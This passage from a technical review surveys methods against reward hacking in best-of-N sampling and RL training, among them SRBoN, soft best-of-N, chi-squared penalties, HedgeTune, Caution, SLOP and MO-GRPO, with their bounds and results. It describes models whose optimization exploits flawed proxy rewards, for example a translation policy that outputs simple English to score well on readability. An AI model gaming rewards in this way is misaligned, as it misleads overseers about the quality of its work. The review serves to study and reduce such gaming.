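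A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a fault, because people like fuller answers too. Hu and colleagues had 25 people compare concise and detailed versions of GPT-4's answers with its standard ones. The concise versions won 11% of the time and the detailed versions 62%. Length alone was not enough when GPT-4 was the judge, since pasting the same answer three times lowered that answer's win rate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods for making reward models less dependent on length lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

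With a cap of 256 tokens, many of the responses that RBoN-L rejected may have been too short. The same rule could make results worse on tasks that need long answers. Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models penalize verbosity so heavily that they score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. RBoN-L might partly offset that error, but its penalty barely changes between long responses. Fein and colleagues instead removed the length signal from five reward models and tested them on grade-school mathematics with 64 candidates per question. Answers were scored by correctness, so a judge's preference for length could not affect the results. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

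Ichihara and colleagues do not report a comparison between responses of equal length or an evaluation by a panel of human judges, either of which would help to separate quality from length. RBoN-L's gains therefore show that Eurus-RM-7B scores its choices higher, but only suggest that people would prefer them.

### Checks and limits

Ichihara and colleagues repeated parts of the evaluation with newer language models. They tested RBoN-WD on responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct for all three datasets, and ran the methods on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They report the same overall result with Qwen as with Mistral, including an advantage for RBoN-WD over the baselines. They also tried three weaker proxies (Beaver, Open Llama and a Tulu reward model) on all three datasets. They present these checks as curves over β, without a table of tuned win rates like the one for Mistral. Eurus-RM-7B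 remained the gold model throughout, so the checks are better evidence on whether the pattern depends on the language model or proxy than on whether it depends on the gold model.

N was 128 in all the main comparisons. Testing several values would have shown whether a penalty delays the decline at large N and how RBoN compares with the simplest alternative, BoN with fewer samples. On harmlessness with SHP-Large, a single random response beat BoN at N = 128, and a well-chosen N between 1 and 128 might have achieved some of RBoN-WD's gain with less computation.

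Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that all their data are in English and that tuning β requires a validation set. They also expect a cautious method to lose performance when the proxy and gold rewards agree closely. They note that many real applications favour the deterministic versions because they are more predictable, and propose analysing those directly in future work.

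## How later research bears on the method

Later researchers have mostly tackled reward hacking with their own methods, so their results bear on SRBoN indirectly. Some have studied theoretically what guarantees are possible when the proxy reward is wrong, and others have run experiments on different ways to limit its influence.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced soft best-of-N as a generalization of BoN. The method draws N responses and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp(R(x, y)/β). It is the equal-weight form of SRBoN-KL, so Theorem 3.1 applies to it.

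Verdun and colleagues analyse how well the method optimizes a given reward, and leave aside whether that reward is accurate. They prove that as N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the distribution that makes the best trade-off between the reward and KL divergence from the language model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from that optimum is at most

sinh²(1/(2β)) / N.

With N = 128, this limit is 0.01 at β = 0.5 and 0.29 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 it is 43, which is too large to be useful, so a weak penalty requires many more samples. For SRBoN, Theorem 3.1 covers only the N responses drawn, but if N is large enough for the chosen β, equal weights approximately extend the protection to every response the language model could produce.

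Verdun and colleagues also claim that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general, but for a fixed β the convergence is faster. Suppose two responses are equally likely and β gives the better one twice the weight. The optimum returns the better response two thirds of the time, while soft best-of-N returns it 50.0%, 58.3% and 62.7% of the time at N = 1, 2 and 4. Each time N doubles, the gap roughly halves and the KL divergence falls to about a quarter of its previous value (0.057, 0.015, 0.003). The upper limit above still holds.

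### Guarantees about the true reward

Regret is the expected true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the method under study. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive limits on regret from the proxy's average squared error over the language model's responses, ε², and from coverage, C. Coverage is low when the model often produces the responses that the comparison policy favours. If that policy always returns a kind of response that the model produces 20% of the time, C is 5.

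For BoN, regret is at most a constant times

R_max × C × log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

where R_max is the highest possible reward, provided N is large enough relative to C. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because a larger sample also gives the proxy more chances to err. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases regret really does grow at this rate.

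Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, β times half the average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)² under π. The best distribution is then

p(y) = π(y) × max(0, (R(y) − λ)/β),

with the cutoff λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response's weight rises in a straight line above the cutoff, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then goes through samples one by one and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight.

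The penalty works because the average size of the proxy's error under p is at most ε times the square root of Σ p(y)²/π(y), and a small chi-squared divergence keeps that sum small. With the best β, regret is at most a constant times √(C ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, however many samples it draws. They also cite their earlier proof that in some cases a KL penalty cannot achieve this bound with any β, which counts against both SRBoN-KL and soft best-of-N.

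Huang and colleagues cite the 2024 method but not SRBoN. Their chi-squared guarantee covers every pattern of error with a given average square, whereas the errors covered by SRBoN's guarantee depend on β. In the earlier example of confident nonsense, the proxy overrates 1% of responses by 7 points. This error falls outside the KL theorem's set for every β, but its average square is only 0.49, so the chi-squared guarantee applies. However, the chi-squared limit on regret contains an unspecified constant, while SRBoN's floor is an exact number. The best β also depends on ε and C, and knowing either requires some true rewards.

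Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite SRBoN in passing and analyse soft best-of-N. They assume that both rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that some responses reach the maximum. Their measure of proxy error, ε_β, ranges from the average squared error when β is very large to the largest squared error when β is zero. With β defined as it is here (theirs is the inverse), the regret of soft best-of-N is at most

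√ε_β (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R_max √(½ log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + β log C₂.

C₁ is one divided by the probability that the language model produces a response with the top proxy score, and C₂ is the same quantity for the true reward. For BoN, the last term disappears, but the first contains the largest error. Softening the choice can therefore lower the limit when a few errors are very large.

These limits are too loose to predict performance. If both chances are one in a million, √C₁ + √C₂ is 2,000, so the first term alone exceeds R_max unless √ε_β is below a two-thousandth of R_max. For BoN with unlimited samples, regret is at most twice the largest error, by a simpler argument that doesn't use C₁ or C₂. Comparing two upper limits also can't prove that soft best-of-N does better than BoN.

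### A defence of plain best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward is often the wrong goal, because people usually supply comparisons rather than scores. They instead use the win rate against a fresh response from the language model, and measure the proxy's error by how often it misorders two such responses. Multiplying all the proxy's scores by ten changes its squared error but not this measure or BoN's choices.

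Under this objective, BoN with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still causes reward hacking, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that ranks N responses by proxy score and returns a random one from the top N/M. However large N becomes, no response is much more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, so the guarantee doesn't deteriorate, although the user still has to choose M. They also construct cases where the chi-squared method does far worse on win rate.

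The invented example from the start of this report can be used to compare these rules, each at the setting that gives it the highest gold score.

| Rule | Best setting | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | none | 5.4 |
| Soft best-of-N, very large N | β = 1.5 | 5.6 |
| BoN | N = 10 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty, very large N | β = 0.44 | 6.5 |
| Random draw from the top fraction | top 21% | 6.8 |

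Exponential weighting does badly here because it most favors the output with the highest proxy score, which is the nonsense. Soft best-of-N could match best-of-N's 6.3 if N were tuned too. The ranking of the methods would change if the proxy made different errors, and best-of-N would be hard to beat with an accurate proxy.

Sriraman and Block say that earlier remedies, including the 2024 embedding penalty, lack guarantees that improve substantially on BoN's. They don't mention SRBoN, which has a guarantee for the worst case over a set of errors, but that guarantee doesn't bound win-rate regret. Sriraman and Block's case for BoN depends on tuning N, which makes the fixed N = 128 in the SRBoN experiments a more serious weakness. Win rate also has a drawback, since it counts a slightly worse response and a dangerous one equally as one loss.

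### Tests of other remedies

Huang and colleagues compared the chi-squared method with BoN at N = 8,192. On GSM8K with the language model Phi-3-Mini and the OASST reward model, BoN lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger ArmoRM, BoN raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. Sriraman and Block, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, say that BoN with a tuned N mostly did better.

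Aminian and colleagues ran a small test of soft best-of-N with a one-billion-parameter model and a language model as judge. With a weak reward model, the performance of best-of-N fell at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced this decline.

**HedgeTune** keeps the selection rule unchanged and looks for the point at which to stop optimizing. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for BoN and some related rules, the average true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimization gets stronger. HedgeTune uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the best N for BoN or the best β for soft best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues report that it found the peak in true reward for both methods and reduced reward hacking.

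They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of samples, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected proxy reward. It needs one setting, while soft best-of-N needs two.

**Caution** lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error is large on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score. RBoN-WD also penalizes unusual responses, but it compares each response with the other samples for the same prompt.

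Yu and colleagues trained the network on responses to GSM8K training problems, without labels. They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Familiarity alone" means choosing the response with the lowest prediction error.

| Test set | BoN, best N | BoN, N = 512 | Caution, N = 512 | Familiarity alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
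| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution at N = 512 beat BoN at BoN's best N. On the other two datasets, it beat BoN at N = 512 but not at BoN's best N, and ignoring the reward model worked better than caution. When using the reward model makes results worse, a penalty only partly fixes the problem.

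**SLOP**, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", deals directly with the flaw in SRBoN-KL. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, aim for a distribution proportional to π(y)^α exp(bR(y)), where b is the weight of the reward. Because the samples already come from π, the method chooses among them in proportion to

π(y)^(α−1) exp(bR(y)).

Soft best-of-N is the case α = 1, and SRBoN-KL with the language model's probabilities corresponds to α = 2. Wang and colleagues note the similarity to the 2024 RBoN-KL.

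They learn α and b from a small set of calibration prompts whose candidate responses have gold scores, adjusting both to raise the average gold score. Either number can become negative, so the method can favour less probable responses or those that a misleading reward model scores lower. In the SRBoN experiments, the language model's probability had a slightly negative correlation with the gold score on two of the three datasets, so calibration might well have produced an α below 1 on those two.

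SLOP can also combine several language models and reward models. In a simplified calculation by Wang and colleagues, four scorers that are each right 84% of the time would together be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 90% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. They ran experiments on visual science questions, using an artificial reward model that favoured wrong answers at a set rate, and on GSM8K, using four language models. They report that calibration reduced reward hacking without lowering performance.

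### From selecting responses to training

Five of the seven SRBoN authors later studied reward hacking in training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs per prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. GRPO adds multiple rewards together before rescaling the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

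The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it produced simple English instead of Japanese. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments were not used in training, rated MO-GRPO's translations above the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's. MO-GRPO gives all rewards equal influence, so a bad reward counts as much as a good one, and it does not protect against an error that all the rewards share.

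### Where the limits come from

Like SRBoN, all these methods limit how far a proxy can determine the result. They differ in what sets the limit and how much they depend on gold labels, which are true rewards or scores from a trusted model.

| Method | What limits the proxy's influence | What needs gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| SRBoN | Distance from a reference distribution over the N samples | Choosing β |
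| Soft best-of-N | KL divergence from the language model | Choosing β |
| Chi-squared penalty | Chi-squared divergence from the language model | Choosing β |
| Top fraction | A cap on how much likelier a response can become | Choosing M |
| HedgeTune | The point where true reward peaks | Finding the peak |
| Caution | How unfamiliar a response is to the trained network | Choosing the penalty's weight |
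| SLOP | Learned weights for the reward and model probability | Learning the weights |
| MO-GRPO | The other rewards | Nothing |

MO-GRPO can do without gold labels because it only balances the proxies against one another.
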